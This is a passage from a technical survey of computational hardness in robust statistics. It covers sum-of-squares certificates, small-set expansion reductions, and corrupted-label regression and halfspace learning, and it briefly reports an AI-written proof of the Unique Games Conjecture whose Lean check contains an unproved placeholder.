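In high dimensions, only degree 2 and perhaps degree 4 are computationally feasible, so results for those degrees matter more in practice. *Sharp Phase Transition for Ellipsoid Fitting* (de la Cerda, Potechin and colleagues, 2026) settles one case exactly, the question of when some ellipsoid centred at the origin passes through N random Gaussian points in d dimensions. Saunderson and colleagues had conjectured that such an ellipsoid almost always exists when N is below about d²/4 and almost never exists when N is above it. The paper proves this, again with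 graph matrices. The previous upper limit was d²/2, from counting the free entries of a symmetric matrix.

An ellipsoid of this kind is a positive semidefinite matrix Λ with xᵀΛx = 1 for every data point x. If we read the entries of Λ as the values Ẽ[vᵢvⱼ], Λ is a solution to a degree-2 SoS program for a direction v along which every point has coordinate 1 or −1, without the condition on the coordinates of v. This A matches three moments, so k = 4 and the expected requirement is of order d² points. The new result gives the constant, and for d = 10,000 the program begins to refute the existence of such a direction at 25 million points. Lattice algorithms can find a direction of this kind from about d points, so this threshold reflects the strength of the program rather than the difficulty of the problem.

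*Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (Li, 2026) shows how much a higher SoS degree can help in learning a linear classifier from corrupted data. The method gives each point a weight and uses an SoS program to keep the weighted moments small in every direction. At degree 2, the program limits only the variance. In Li's hard example, the clean data include small clusters at distance σ/√ε on either side of the centre, where σ² is the variance allowed. The adversary places the poisoned points in the same clusters.

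A fraction ε of poisoned points at that distance adds ε·σ²/ε = σ² to the variance, which is exactly the amount allowed. These points can then pull on the classifier with a strength of about √ε·σ. A method that doesn't use the labels can't identify them, because clean points lie in the same places.

The clusters have a very large fourth moment, about σ⁴/ε, so this example does not work against a degree-4 program. In general, a program of degree 2t limits the pull to order ε^(1−1/(2t)). Its running time is polynomial for fixed t, with an exponent proportional to t. At ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.1 for degree 2, 0.03 for degree 4 and 0.02 for degree 6, ignoring a constant factor that grows with t. Li's barriers apply only to methods that rely on such certified moments, and a learner that uses the data in another way might avoid them.

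## Certifying that clean data are well behaved

The moment bounds that its program can certify limit the robustness of Li's classifier, and the same holds for most estimators that try to improve on the spectral filter. These estimators rely on the inliers being well behaved in every direction at once, so they need a certificate of that behaviour. For some datasets, computing such a certificate appears to be hard, and collecting more samples does not help. The evidence comes from reductions, so it covers every polynomial-time algorithm, unlike the lower bounds of the previous sections.

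### Bounded moments and resilience

A distribution with mean μ has bounded p-th moments if the average of |v·(x − μ)|^p is at most 1 for every unit vector v. For p = 2, this means the variance is at most 1 in every direction. A larger p allows fewer points far from the mean.

By Hölder's inequality, any fraction ε of such a distribution contributes at most ε^(1−1/p) to the mean along v. With unlimited computing time, one can therefore estimate the mean by searching for a set of (1−ε)N data points whose p-th moments are bounded in every direction and returning the set's average. Given enough samples, the clean points form such a set, so the search succeeds. The set it finds contains at most εN poisoned points and omits at most εN clean ones, so its average differs from that of the clean points by only O(ε^(1−1/p)).

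No estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For p = 4 and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.001. Suppose one data point in 10,000 lies at distance 10 in some direction and all the others lie at zero. The fourth moment is about 10⁴/10⁴ = 1, so every point could be clean, and then the mean is 0.001. But an adversary could also have added the distant points, and then the mean of the clean points is zero. The data are the same in both cases, so any estimate is off by at least 0.0005 in one of them.

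Polynomial-time methods that make no further assumption reach only an error of O(√ε), which is 0.01 here, or ten times as much. As in Li's example, poisoned points at distance 1/√ε = 100 in a single direction add no more variance than clean data may have, yet they move the average by 0.01. Anyone who knew the direction would immediately notice the poisoned points, because the fourth moment they produce there is 100⁴/10⁴ = 10,000, when it should be at most 1.

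The gap depends on the clean covariance being unknown. Suppose instead that the clean variance is exactly 1 in every direction, as it was for the spectral filter. With four bounded moments, deleting a fraction ε of the clean points lowers the variance by at most √ε, so the adversary can hide only about that much extra variance. Shifting the mean by δ adds δ²/ε to the variance, so δ can be at most about ε^(3/4), which is the optimal rate. Bounded moments alone guarantee only that the variance is at most 1, so the clean data may have almost no variance in some direction, and the adversary can then add a full unit of variance there.

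Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant proposed a weaker condition called resilience. A distribution is (σ, ε)-resilient if deleting any part of it with probability at most ε moves the mean μ by at most σ. Equivalently, no part with probability ε has an average further than σ(1−ε)/ε from μ. Bounded variance implies resilience with σ of order √ε, and bounded p-th moments imply it with σ of order ε^(1−1/p). Resilience restricts parts of the distribution only at scale ε, rather than at every scale as bounded moments do.

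The slow search also works under resilience, with error O(σ). When σ is much smaller than √ε, this is again smaller than the error of any efficient method Hopkins and Li knew of in 2019. Even for σ = √ε, the efficient method they cite has an error larger by a factor of √log(1/ε).

### What a certificate has to prove

The slow search must check each candidate set by finding the direction in which its p-th moment is largest. For p = 2, that direction is the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix. For p = 4, the search must maximise a degree-4 polynomial in d variables over unit vectors, and such a polynomial can have a great many local maxima.

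In 2018, two research groups partly solved this problem with estimators based on sum-of-squares (SoS) programs, which can use a moment bound only if it has an SoS proof. When the clean data's moment bounds have such proofs, the estimators reach the better error in polynomial time.

This approach cannot work for all data with bounded moments if the small-set expansion hypothesis, a conjecture about graphs, is true. Barak and colleagues showed in 2012 that approximating the largest fourth moment to within a constant factor is at least as hard as the small-set expansion problem. Hopkins and Li simplified the reduction and extended it to robust statistics.

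### Small sets that a random walk rarely leaves

In a graph with N vertices, each with the same number of neighbours, the expansion of a set of vertices is the probability that a random walk started at a random vertex of the set leaves the set in one step. In a social network, a close-knit community has low expansion because most of its members' friends belong to it.

The small-set expansion hypothesis, which Raghavendra and Steurer proposed in 2010, states that for every η > 0 there is some ε > 0 for which it is NP-hard to distinguish N-vertex graphs in which some set of εN vertices has expansion at most η from those in which every set of εN vertices has expansion at least 1 − η. Graphs of the second kind are called small-set expanders. With η = ε = 0.01, for example, the task would be to distinguish a social network in which some group of 1% of the members keeps 99% of its friendships inside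 the group from one in which every group of that size has at least 99% of its friendships with outsiders.

There are too many sets of εN vertices to check one by one. Eigenvectors of the graph are useful for finding large sets with low expansion, but a small set can be spread over many eigenvectors so that no single one reveals it. The reduction to robust statistics uses all of those eigenvectors together.

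### From a graph to a dataset

The reduction turns each vertex into a data point, using a construction called the spectral embedding.

1. Form the N × N matrix G whose (i, j) entry is the probability that the random walk moves from vertex i to vertex j.
2. Keep all eigenvectors of G with eigenvalue at least ½, choosing them perpendicular to one another and of length 1. Let d be their number.
3. For vertex i, list the i-th entries of these d eigenvectors and multiply them by √N. This list is the data point.

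Because the eigenvectors are perpendicular and have equal length, the average of (v·x)² over the dataset is 1 for every unit vector v. A method that uses only second moments therefore gives no information about the graph from these points except the dimension d. One of the eigenvectors is constant, so the mean is at distance 1 from the origin, which is negligible compared with the distances below.

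The embedding maps a small set T with low expansion to a cluster far from the origin. Components along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues fade quickly as the walk proceeds, while components along the eigenvectors kept in the embedding persist. A walk that starts in T mostly stays there, so T's indicator vector (1 on T and 0 elsewhere) must lie mostly in the span of the kept eigenvectors. Let c be the share of its squared length in that span. The kept eigenvalues are at most 1 and the others are below ½, so a step from T stays in T with probability at most c + (1−c)/2. If T has expansion at most η, this probability is at least 1 − η, so c ≥ 1 − 2η.

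The mean of T's data points has squared length cN/|T|, which is c/ε when T has εN vertices. With ε = 0.0001 and η = 0.01, this mean is at least 99 from the origin, and the maximum for any set of that size is 100. Hopkins and Li prove the bound with ½ − η in place of 1 − 2η, which is enough for their purposes.

A small-set expander has no such cluster. Suppose some εN of its points had a distant average. Then a large part of the set's indicator vector would lie in the span of the kept eigenvectors, and a step of the walk shrinks that part by at most half. After one step from the set, the walk would therefore still be concentrated on relatively few vertices. A local version of Cheeger's inequality, which relates eigenvalues to expansion, then implies that there is a small set where the walk stays with noticeable probability, which contradicts the definition of a small-set expander. For sets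 much smaller than εN, the proof uses several steps of the walk, until it has spread out far enough.

### Certification is hard under the standard hypothesis

Finding a small set with low expansion is thus the same as finding a small part of a dataset with a distant average, which is what resilience forbids. Hopkins and Li prove that, under the small-set expansion hypothesis, for every small constant s there is an ε for which one cannot efficiently tell these two kinds of dataset apart unless P = NP:

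- datasets that are (s√ε, ε)-resilient, and
- datasets that are not even (0.4√ε, ε)-resilient.

The proof takes s to be about 2η^(1/8). A tenfold difference between the two cases, with s = 0.04, requires η to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The hypothesis guarantees only that some ε exists for each η, so the theorem does not establish hardness at any particular ε, such as 0.0001.

The cluster, a fraction ε of the points at distance about 1/√ε, gives a fourth moment of at least about 1/ε. Barak and colleagues had shown that such a large fourth moment is hard to tell from a small one, but the well-behaved dataset in their reduction had few other guarantees. A statistician might hope that assuming the clean data have Gaussian-sized moments up to order 100 makes the fourth moment easier to certify.

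Hopkins and Li show that it does not. They add a step that averages points, which reduces the moments of the well-behaved dataset to Gaussian size up to any fixed order. The cluster in the other dataset remains after the averaging. Telling the two datasets apart is still hard even if the moment that is too large has order only slightly above 2. This answered a question Jacob Steinhardt posed in 2018.

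The two theorems assume slightly different versions of the hypothesis. The version for resilience concerns sets of exactly εN vertices, because a cluster of, say, √N points would not violate resilience at scale ε. The version for moments concerns all sets of up to εN vertices, because even a tiny cluster can make a moment large if it is far enough out. Researchers often treat the two versions as interchangeable, but Hopkins and Li knew of no proof that either implies the other.

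Hardt and Moitra (2013) had earlier reduced small-set expansion to the problem of finding a low-dimensional subspace that contains a large fraction of the data. In their hard dataset, the variance in some directions is exponentially larger than in others. Hopkins and Li's datasets have the same second moment in every direction and otherwise satisfy conditions that statisticians commonly assume, so they are harder to dismiss.

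### Estimation is hard under a stronger hypothesis

An estimator only has to return a vector close to μ. It doesn't have to certify anything, and it might succeed without determining whether the data contain a distant cluster. The theorems above are therefore evidence that the current approach cannot reach a better error, but they don't rule out a better error from a different approach.

Suppose we run an accurate estimator on the embedded points of a graph. If the graph is a small-set expander, all the points could be clean, so the estimator must return roughly their mean. If the graph has a set of εN vertices with low expansion, we would like to treat the points in that set as corrupted. The mean of the remaining points is about √ε away from the overall mean, and an estimator that returned the mean of the remaining points would reveal the set.

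But the estimator's guarantee holds only if those other points are resilient, and the graph may contain more small sets with low expansion. Each would form another distant cluster among the supposedly clean points. The estimator could then return anything, including the overall mean, in which case its output would not distinguish the two kinds of graph.

Hopkins and Li exclude this case by strengthening the hypothesis. Their unique small-set expansion hypothesis states that the problem stays NP-hard even when a graph with a low-expansion set S of εN vertices is guaranteed to have no other such set disjoint from S. Despite its name, the hypothesis has no direct connection with the Unique Games Conjecture. The points outside S are then resilient, so the points in S are a valid corruption and the estimator must detect the shift they cause. Under this hypothesis, no polynomial-time estimator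 for resilient data can have an error of lower order than √ε, unless P = NP.

The adversary in this reduction only adds points, so the gap remains under additive contamination. The construction resembles the earlier example with 5% poison. In the direction of the cluster, the poison supplies nearly all of the second moment, bringing the total to 1, as in every other direction. Here, however, the clean data come from a worst-case graph. The theorem concerns estimators that must handle every resilient distribution, and it does not imply that a typical resilient distribution is difficult.

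The strengthened hypothesis is much less tested than the original. Hopkins and Li had not seen it in earlier work, and their argument for it is that they know of no algorithmic technique that could refute it. They left open whether the original hypothesis is enough.

The estimation theorem also covers only resilience. Data with bounded fourth moments satisfy a stricter condition, which an algorithm might exploit. For the gap between 0.001 and 0.01 at p = 4, the reduction is therefore evidence only that certification is hard. Statistical query bounds cannot show that estimation is hard too, because they do not count the time spent processing query answers.

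### Data whose moments have certificates

Many common distributions have moment bounds that are easy to prove. Suppose the coordinates of x are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Then the fourth moment of x along a vector v is 3‖v‖⁴ − 2Σvᵢ⁴. This is at most 3‖v‖⁴ because the difference, 2Σvᵢ⁴, is a sum of squares. The identity bounds the fourth moment in every direction without a search over directions.

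A distribution has an SoS-certifiable m-th moment, for even m, if B^m‖v‖^m minus the average of (v·(x − μ))^m is a sum of squared polynomials in v, where B is the bound on the moment's m-th root. If the m-th moment of the clean data is certifiable with constant B, an SoS program estimates the mean with error O(ε^(1−1/m)). For fixed m, its running time and the number of samples it needs are polynomial in d and 1/ε, with an exponent that grows with m.

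By 2018, researchers had such certificates for distributions that have independent coordinates, are rotationally symmetric, or satisfy a Poincaré inequality, which roughly means that no bottleneck divides the distribution into two large parts. Subgaussian distributions, whose m-th moment in every direction is at most (C√m)^m for all m, as for a Gaussian, were a natural candidate for a broader class. But some of them have bottlenecks. For example, an equal mixture of N(0, 0.5·I) and N(0, 1.5·I) is subgaussian, but for d = 10,000 its points lie close to two spheres of radius 71 and 122, with almost nothing in between. The proof based on the Poincaré inequality fails for this mixture, and many experts suspected that some subgaussian distributions had no certificates.

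Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024), in *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications*, proved that every subgaussian distribution has sum-of-squares certificates bounding its moments. The certificates exist for the m-th moment for every even m, and the certified bound exceeds the subgaussian one by at most a factor of C^m, where C is a universal constant.

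The proof shows that the sums of squares exist without constructing them. If one did not exist, then by duality some pseudo-expectation (the false average over directions from the previous section) would assign the distribution a moment above the claimed bound, so it is enough to show that no pseudo-expectation can do this. The proof rewrites the largest value that a pseudo-expectation can assign as the maximum of a family of random quantities, then reduces the problem to a family that depends linearly on the data. For linear families, a theorem of Talagrand shows that the expected maximum for subgaussian data is at most a constant times the expected maximum for Gaussian data.

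Before this result, the best efficient guarantee for subgaussian data with unknown covariance was an error of O(√ε). For any fixed m, an efficient algorithm now achieves O(ε^(1−1/m)). At ε = 0.0001, ignoring constants, this gives 0.001 for m = 4 and about 0.0003 for m = 8. The latter is close to the optimal ε√log(1/ε). The same theorem shows that clustering a mixture of well-separated subgaussian distributions is computationally no harder than clustering separated Gaussians, which many researchers had doubted.

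The hidden-direction lower bounds still suggest that an efficient algorithm needs at least d^Ω(m) samples to reach error ε^(1−1/m), while about d/ε samples are enough in principle for the optimal error. The 2024 theorem therefore removes the obstacle to certification for subgaussian data, but not the obstacle from matching moments.

Log-concave distributions, such as the uniform distribution on a convex body, can have heavier tails than a Gaussian, so the theorem does not cover all of them. For these, certificates follow from the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture, according to which the best flat cut through such a distribution is as good as the best cut of any shape, up to a constant independent of the dimension. In *Solving a 31-year-old grand challenge in mathematics*, Zhang (2026) describes his proof of the conjecture with another researcher.

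### Many moments are not all moments

Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that the 2024 theorem is consistent with the hardness of certification, because a subgaussian distribution has bounded moments of every order, while the hardness result controls moments only up to a fixed order. For any such order, the reduction of Hopkins and Li gives datasets whose moments up to that order are all of Gaussian size, but whose fourth moment has no SoS certificate if the small-set expansion hypothesis holds.

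The hard datasets cannot satisfy this because their clean distribution is uniform on a finite set of points, which forces some of its higher moments to be far too large. For example, if a trillion points in 10,000 dimensions have second moment 1 in every direction, their average squared length is 10,000, so at least one point has length 100 or more. In its own direction, a point of length 100 contributes 100⁶/10¹² = 1 to the sixth moment, which is harmless. But it contributes 10²⁸ to the 20th moment, while a Gaussian's 20th moment is about 7 × 10⁸.

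A finite sample from a subgaussian distribution also has some high moments that are too large. But the distribution itself has a certificate at every order, and for any fixed order the certificate carries over to a large enough sample. The points of the hard instance, by contrast, do not come from a subgaussian distribution.

Diakonikolas and colleagues say that their theorem holds if the moments are bounded up to order about d times a power of log d. The hardness result holds for any number of bounded moments that stays fixed as d grows. Neither result covers the range in between. Assuming that the clean data have 100 bounded moments is therefore computationally much weaker than assuming Gaussian-like tail decay, even though an estimator with unlimited time achieves similar error under both assumptions.

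### The Unique Games proof

The hardness of certification is only as credible as the small-set expansion hypothesis, and a result from October 2026 bears indirectly on that hypothesis. In a unique game, each variable must receive one of a fixed number of labels. Each constraint pairs up the labels of two variables, so the label of one determines the only acceptable label of the other. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find by trying each label for one variable and following the constraints from there. But Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture is that it is NP-hard to tell a game in which some assignment satisfies nearly all constraints from one in which no assignment satisfies more than a tiny fraction.

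OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture, written by one of its AI models, on 6 October 2026. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the proof is a polynomial-time reduction from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, to unique games with a fixed set of labels. Fortnow (2026) noted the next day, in *Open No More*, that the proof comes with a formalization in the proof-checking language Lean. However, *Graph Partitioning with Demands* (2026) does not treat the conjecture as established, because the Lean verification contains a "sorry", a placeholder that makes Lean accept a step without proof. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture is important for optimisation because it implies that, for many problems, finding an approximation even slightly better than a semidefinite program's is NP-hard.

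Raghavendra and Steurer showed in 2010 that the small-set expansion hypothesis implies the Unique Games Conjecture. Nobody had proved the converse, so a proof of the conjecture would not settle the hypothesis. The hypothesis is equivalent to a stronger form of the conjecture, in which the graph formed by the variables and constraints must be a small-set expander. A reduction that produces hard games on other graphs does not establish this stronger form.

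A refutation of the conjecture would also refute the hypothesis, so the proof, if correct, rules out one way the hypothesis could fail. Researchers still treat the hypothesis as unproved. Two papers from November 2026 assume it to derive hardness results, *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) for a problem about routing through spanning trees and *Two (2+ε)-Approximation Algorithms for Minimum Spanning Tree Interdiction* (2026) for a problem about deleting edges from a network.

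The hardness of certification might also be provable without the hypothesis. OpenAI's release includes direct reductions for several problems whose hardness had previously depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, including Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups with the most edges between them. A similar reduction from 3SAT to certifying fourth moments would make the obstacle for SoS estimators depend only on P ≠ NP, though proving that estimation itself is hard would still require a separate argument.

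## Regression and classification with corrupted labels

The tasks so far have been to estimate a property of a distribution, such as its mean. Regression and classification use training pairs (x, y) to learn to predict a response or label y from a vector x of d predictors. An adversary may change x, y or both. Changing only y is the mildest of these attacks, but it can create gaps that don't appear when the adversary adds whole pairs.

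### Clean predictors and corrupted responses

In the standard model of linear regression, x follows N(0, I), y is β·x plus normal noise with standard deviation σ, and the task is to estimate the coefficient vector β. If an adversary adds arbitrary pairs until they make up a fraction ε of the data, the smallest achievable error is of order σ(√(d/N) + ε). Polynomial-time algorithms come close to this as long as the statistician knows the covariance of the predictors.

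*Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* studies an adversary who cannot touch the predictors. For each x, with probability ε, it replaces the response with a value that may depend on x. Median regression, which minimises the sum of the absolute prediction errors, is a linear program and therefore fast. Its error is again of order σ(√(d/N) + ε). With unlimited time one can do better, and the best possible rate is

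σ(√(d/N) + ε/√log(Nε²/d + e)), where e ≈ 2.718.

The error now tends to zero as the data grow, even if ε stays fixed, but it falls slowly. At ε = 0.1, a million data points per dimension reduce the second term from 0.1σ to about 0.03σ, ignoring constants.

The improvement comes from extreme predictors. With a single predictor, the adversary can shift the median response at any given x by only about σε. That shift changes the estimated slope a third as much at x = 3 as at x = 1, so discarding the points with small |x| before running median regression improves the estimate. With many predictors, keeping only the longest vectors doesn't work, because nearly all of them have length about √d. About 0.3% of the points lie more than 3 from the centre along any one direction, but these are different points for each direction. The slow estimator has to search over all directions, using only the points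 far out along each.

About (d/ε²)·e^(ε²/δ²) samples are enough in principle to reach an error of σδ, where δ is below ε. A statistical query (SQ) algorithm must either make a number of queries exponential in a power of d or use a tolerance that corresponds to d^Ω(ε²/δ²) samples. Without that many queries, an SQ algorithm with a polynomial sample size can therefore only reach a δ of at least a constant times ε, which median regression already achieves.

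In the proof, β is the hidden direction among the examples that share one response y. The adversary mixes in false examples so that, for every y, the predictors match about ε²/δ² Gaussian moments along β. It can't add or remove predictors, so any excess it creates at one value of y must be offset by a deficit at others. Matching m moments gives a bound of about d^((m+1)/4) samples, which exceeds d only when m is above 3, so the theorem does not establish a gap for errors only slightly below σε.

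The gap also depends on the assumption that the adversary corrupts at most a fraction ε of the responses at every x. If the fraction only has to average ε over x, the adversary can concentrate on the extreme predictors that the slow estimator relies on. The best possible error then returns to order σ(√(d/N) + ε), which fast methods reach up to a logarithmic factor, so the gap closes. An attacker who can choose which labels to change is closer to this second case.

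### Noise chosen without seeing the predictors

Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination*, consider a weaker adversary. The response is y = β·x + z, where z is independent of x and equals zero with probability at least α. Otherwise z may follow any distribution, and α may be far below ½.

About d/α samples suffice in principle. They contain more than d clean points, and with probability 1, β is the only coefficient vector that fits more than d points exactly, so an exhaustive search can find it. Known polynomial-time algorithms need about d/α² samples. For d = 10,000 and α = 0.01, that is 100 million samples instead of 1 million.

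The SQ lower bound is about √d/α² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the same example this is a million samples, no more than the task needs in principle. The bound shows a gap only when α is below 1/√d, but it rules out any efficient SQ algorithm that replaces 1/α² with a smaller power of 1/α. Diakonikolas and colleagues conjecture that the true requirement is d/α². Proving this would take different examples, because a fast algorithm solves the ones used for the current bound with √d/α² samples.

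In those examples, z is always a multiple of a small spacing, with Gaussian weights. To an SQ algorithm it looks like ordinary Gaussian noise, and if it were Gaussian, √d/α² samples would be necessary even with unlimited time. But lattice algorithms can exploit noise that is exactly discrete, and they could probably solve these examples from about d samples. This bound is therefore weaker evidence about polynomial-time algorithms in general than the one for adaptive corruption.

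### When most examples are bad

The gap is much larger in list-decodable regression, where only a fraction α < ½ of the pairs follow the regression model and the rest are arbitrary. As in list-decodable mean estimation, the algorithm returns a short list of candidates.

Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression*, show that about d/α³ samples suffice in principle to produce a list of O(1/α) candidates, at least one of which has error of order (σ/α)√log(1/α). No list of size polynomial in 1/α can guarantee an error below order (σ/α)/√log(1/α), however large the sample. The algorithms known at the time needed d^O(1/α⁴) samples and d^O(1/α⁸) time to estimate β to within ¼, where 1/α⁴ is 256 for α = ¼.

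The lower bound applies when β has length at most 1 and σ is at most α. An SQ algorithm that finds β to within ¼ must use a tolerance of about d^(−Ω(1/√α))/σ, unless it makes exponentially many queries or returns an exponentially long list. This supports a running time of the form d^poly(1/α), but leaves a wide range for the exponent, from about 1/√α to 1/α⁴. At α = 0.01, these are 10 and 100 million.

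The construction again fixes y and hides β by matching moments. Given y, the clean predictors follow a narrow Gaussian along β, with mean proportional to y. As |y| grows, the mean moves further from zero, and the adversary needs a larger share of outliers to disguise the Gaussian. The total share of outliers cannot exceed 1 − α, so the proof uses slightly fewer at common values of y and many more at extreme values, which clean examples rarely take.

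Some of the difficulty in list-decodable regression is statistical. *List-Decodable Linear Regression* (2019) proves that the predictors must not concentrate too heavily on any hyperplane through the origin. Suppose that each of the d coordinates of x is 1 or −1 at random, and that y equals the first coordinate in half the examples and its negative in the other half. Then y is a random sign independent of x. Any other coordinate would give the same data distribution, so the list needs d entries. Gaussian predictors avoid this problem, and the gap for them is computational.

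*List-Decodable Regression via Expander Sketching* (Pourali, Hashemian and Ardeshir-Larijani, 2025) claims to close the gap with a fast algorithm that sorts examples into random buckets and combines the results robustly. The stated error tends to zero as the sample grows, which contradicts the lower bound of order (σ/α)/√log(1/α). The claim can't be correct as stated, so the gap remains open.

Extra structure in the data helps. In *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025) suppose that examples arrive in batches, such as all the ratings from one user, and that a fraction α of the batches are entirely clean. An earlier polynomial-time algorithm needed batches of about 1/α examples, but the new one works with batches of size α^(−c) for any constant c > 0, if sum-of-squares proofs bound enough of the predictors' moments. The number of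 batches it needs is polynomial in d, with an exponent that grows as c shrinks. At α = 0.01, taking c = ½ reduces the batch size from about 100 to about 10, ignoring constants. Batches much smaller than log(1/α) probably don't help, because an algorithm for them would also solve the single-example problem more efficiently than is thought possible.

### Halfspaces with Massart noise

A halfspace is a classifier that labels x as +1 if w·x ≥ θ and as −1 otherwise, for some weight vector w and threshold θ. Under Massart noise, an unknown halfspace gives the correct labels, and each label flips with a probability η(x) that may depend on x but never exceeds η. The inputs x are clean and may follow any distribution.

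The true halfspace's error rate, called OPT, is the average of η(x), which may be far below η. For example, if labels are wrong 30% of the time on 1% of the inputs and always right elsewhere, η is 0.3 and OPT is 0.003. In principle, about d/γ² samples are enough to reach an error of OPT + γ. Efficient algorithms are only guaranteed to reach η + γ, which is just over 30% in this example. That guarantee dates from 2019. Diakonikolas and Kane (2020) point out in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* that before then, nobody knew an efficient algorithm that reached even 49% error for η = 1%.

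| Label noise | Best error in principle | Error of efficient learners, for arbitrary inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | close to 0 |
| Every label flips with probability exactly η | η | close to η |
| Massart: each label flips with probability at most η | OPT, possibly far below η | close to η |
| Adversary flips any fraction OPT of the labels | OPT | close to ½ |

Diakonikolas and Kane prove that no efficient SQ algorithm can reach an error below a constant times η. *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Nasser and Tiegel, 2022) raises this bound to η, matching the error that known algorithms achieve. Both results hold even when OPT shrinks almost as fast as a power of 1/d. In the second, every η(x) is either 0 or η, so the vast majority of labels can be free of noise. The problem becomes easy if OPT is well below 1/d, because a training set large enough to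 learn from will probably contain no wrong labels.

### Where the hidden direction enters

The construction of Nasser and Tiegel starts in a space of low dimension m with a hidden direction v. Along v, inputs labelled +1 follow a distribution A and inputs labelled −1 follow a distribution B. Both groups are standard Gaussian in all other directions. A fraction 1 − η of the examples have the label +1, so a classifier that always predicts +1 has error η. The aim is to make it hard to find a better classifier.

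A is a Gaussian restricted to narrow, evenly spaced intervals, which hardly changes its low moments. Even a Gaussian restricted to the whole numbers has a variance within 0.0000003 of 1 and a fourth moment within 0.00001 of 3. B is the same except near the origin, where its intervals sit slightly to one side of A's, so the position of x along v determines the label exactly there. Far from the origin, A and B coincide, and a label is −1 with probability η whatever x is. With +1 as the correct label there, this is Massart noise at rate η. It affects only the rare points far from the origin, so OPT is tiny. Someone who knew v could classify almost perfectly, but an SQ algorithm needs too many queries or too fine a tolerance to find v.

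The label alternates between intervals along v, so the correct rule isn't yet a halfspace. But a polynomial in x·v can have the right sign on each interval, and any polynomial in x is a linear function of products of x's coordinates. The construction therefore replaces x with the list of all these products up to a certain degree. The correct rule is a halfspace in this much larger space, which has dimension d.

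Diakonikolas and Kane explain why this step is unavoidable. If both classes match enough Gaussian moments, any halfspace in the original space gives nearly the same average output on each, which cannot happen under Massart noise. The lower bound therefore depends on unusual inputs. When the inputs are Gaussian or similarly well behaved, efficient algorithms reach OPT for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin.

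The number of coordinates also grows quickly. A polynomial of degree 6 in 20 variables already has 230,230 terms, and it can separate only three intervals from the rest of the line. Nasser and Tiegel's theorem applies only when log d/(log log d)³ exceeds a constant times log(1/OPT). For OPT = 1%, d must be more than 10^800 even if the constant is 1. The result explains why decades of work produced no general algorithm with error near OPT, but it does not imply that a particular dataset is hard.

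### From restricted algorithms to all algorithms

*Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) proves almost the same limit for every polynomial-time algorithm, including those whose output is not a halfspace. The proof assumes that Learning with Errors, a lattice problem used in cryptography, takes nearly exponential time. That problem is to tell whether numbers y are random or were generated from a secret vector s as y = s·x plus a little noise, with all arithmetic done modulo a fixed number.

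Their reduction turns such samples into a classification problem.

1. Convert the problem to a version in which the coordinates of x are uniform between 0 and 1, arithmetic wraps around at 1, and every entry of s is 1 or −1.
2. Choose a spacing b and an offset a between 0 and b. Keep only samples for which by is close to a.
3. Replace x with a random Gaussian vector x′ whose coordinates differ from those of bx by multiples of b. If y came from s, then s·x′ must be close to a, a + b, a − b and so on, so x′ lies in thin layers perpendicular to s. If y was random, x′ is simply Gaussian.
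4. Repeat with different offsets for the two labels, so that the layers resemble the intervals of the SQ construction. Expand each x′ into products of coordinates and run the learner.

If the samples came from s, a good learner finds a classifier with error well below η. If y was random, the labels are nearly unrelated to the inputs, and no classifier can achieve such low error. Measuring the classifier's error on fresh samples therefore distinguishes the two cases, which solves Learning with Errors.

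The noise in y complicates the last step because it blurs the layers and creates small regions where both labels are equally likely, which cannot occur under Massart noise with η below ½. The proof removes these regions by cutting intervals out of the distribution for one label. The final theorem rules out errors below a constant times η. This is slightly weaker than the SQ bound of Nasser and Tiegel, but it holds regardless of how the algorithm uses its data.

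### Inputs altered after training

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone changes slightly at test time to make a classifier fail, even if its training data were clean. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, showed that learning a classifier that withstands such changes can also be computationally hard. They constructed a task in which a linear classifier is easy to learn but not robust. A polynomial number of samples is enough in principle to learn a classifier that withstands large changes, yet an SQ algorithm needs exponentially many queries to learn one that withstands even small changes. The construction hides two well-separated classes in a random subspace of several dimensions, where both match many Gaussian moments. Bubeck and colleagues thought that a fast algorithm for this real-valued task would be a remarkable breakthrough,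 because all known exceptions to SQ hardness then involved linear equations over finite fields. Lattice algorithms have since provided an exception with real-valued data, which weakens this argument but does not refute the 2018 result.

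## How strong the evidence of hardness is

A lower bound for a restricted class of algorithms becomes evidence about all fast algorithms through an argument in three steps.

1. Every algorithm in the class, such as statistical query (SQ) algorithms or low-degree sum-of-squares (SoS) programs, fails on some family of corrupted datasets.
2. On problems of this kind, the best algorithm in the class does about as well as any efficient algorithm.
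3. So no efficient algorithm succeeds on those datasets.

Lower bounds showing that a restricted class of algorithms fails are theorems. What is disputed is whether all efficient algorithms then fail too. Nobody has proved this inference, and it is wrong for some problems, such as learning parities without noise. Anyone who relies on it has to say which problems it covers, and the most precise attempts to do so concern low-degree tests.

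### Low-degree tests

A low-degree test computes a polynomial f of all the numbers in the dataset. Its advantage is the difference between f's average on corrupted data and its average on clean data, divided by f's standard deviation on clean data. If the largest advantage of any polynomial of degree D stays bounded as the problem grows, no polynomial of that degree reliably separates the two cases by its mean and variance.

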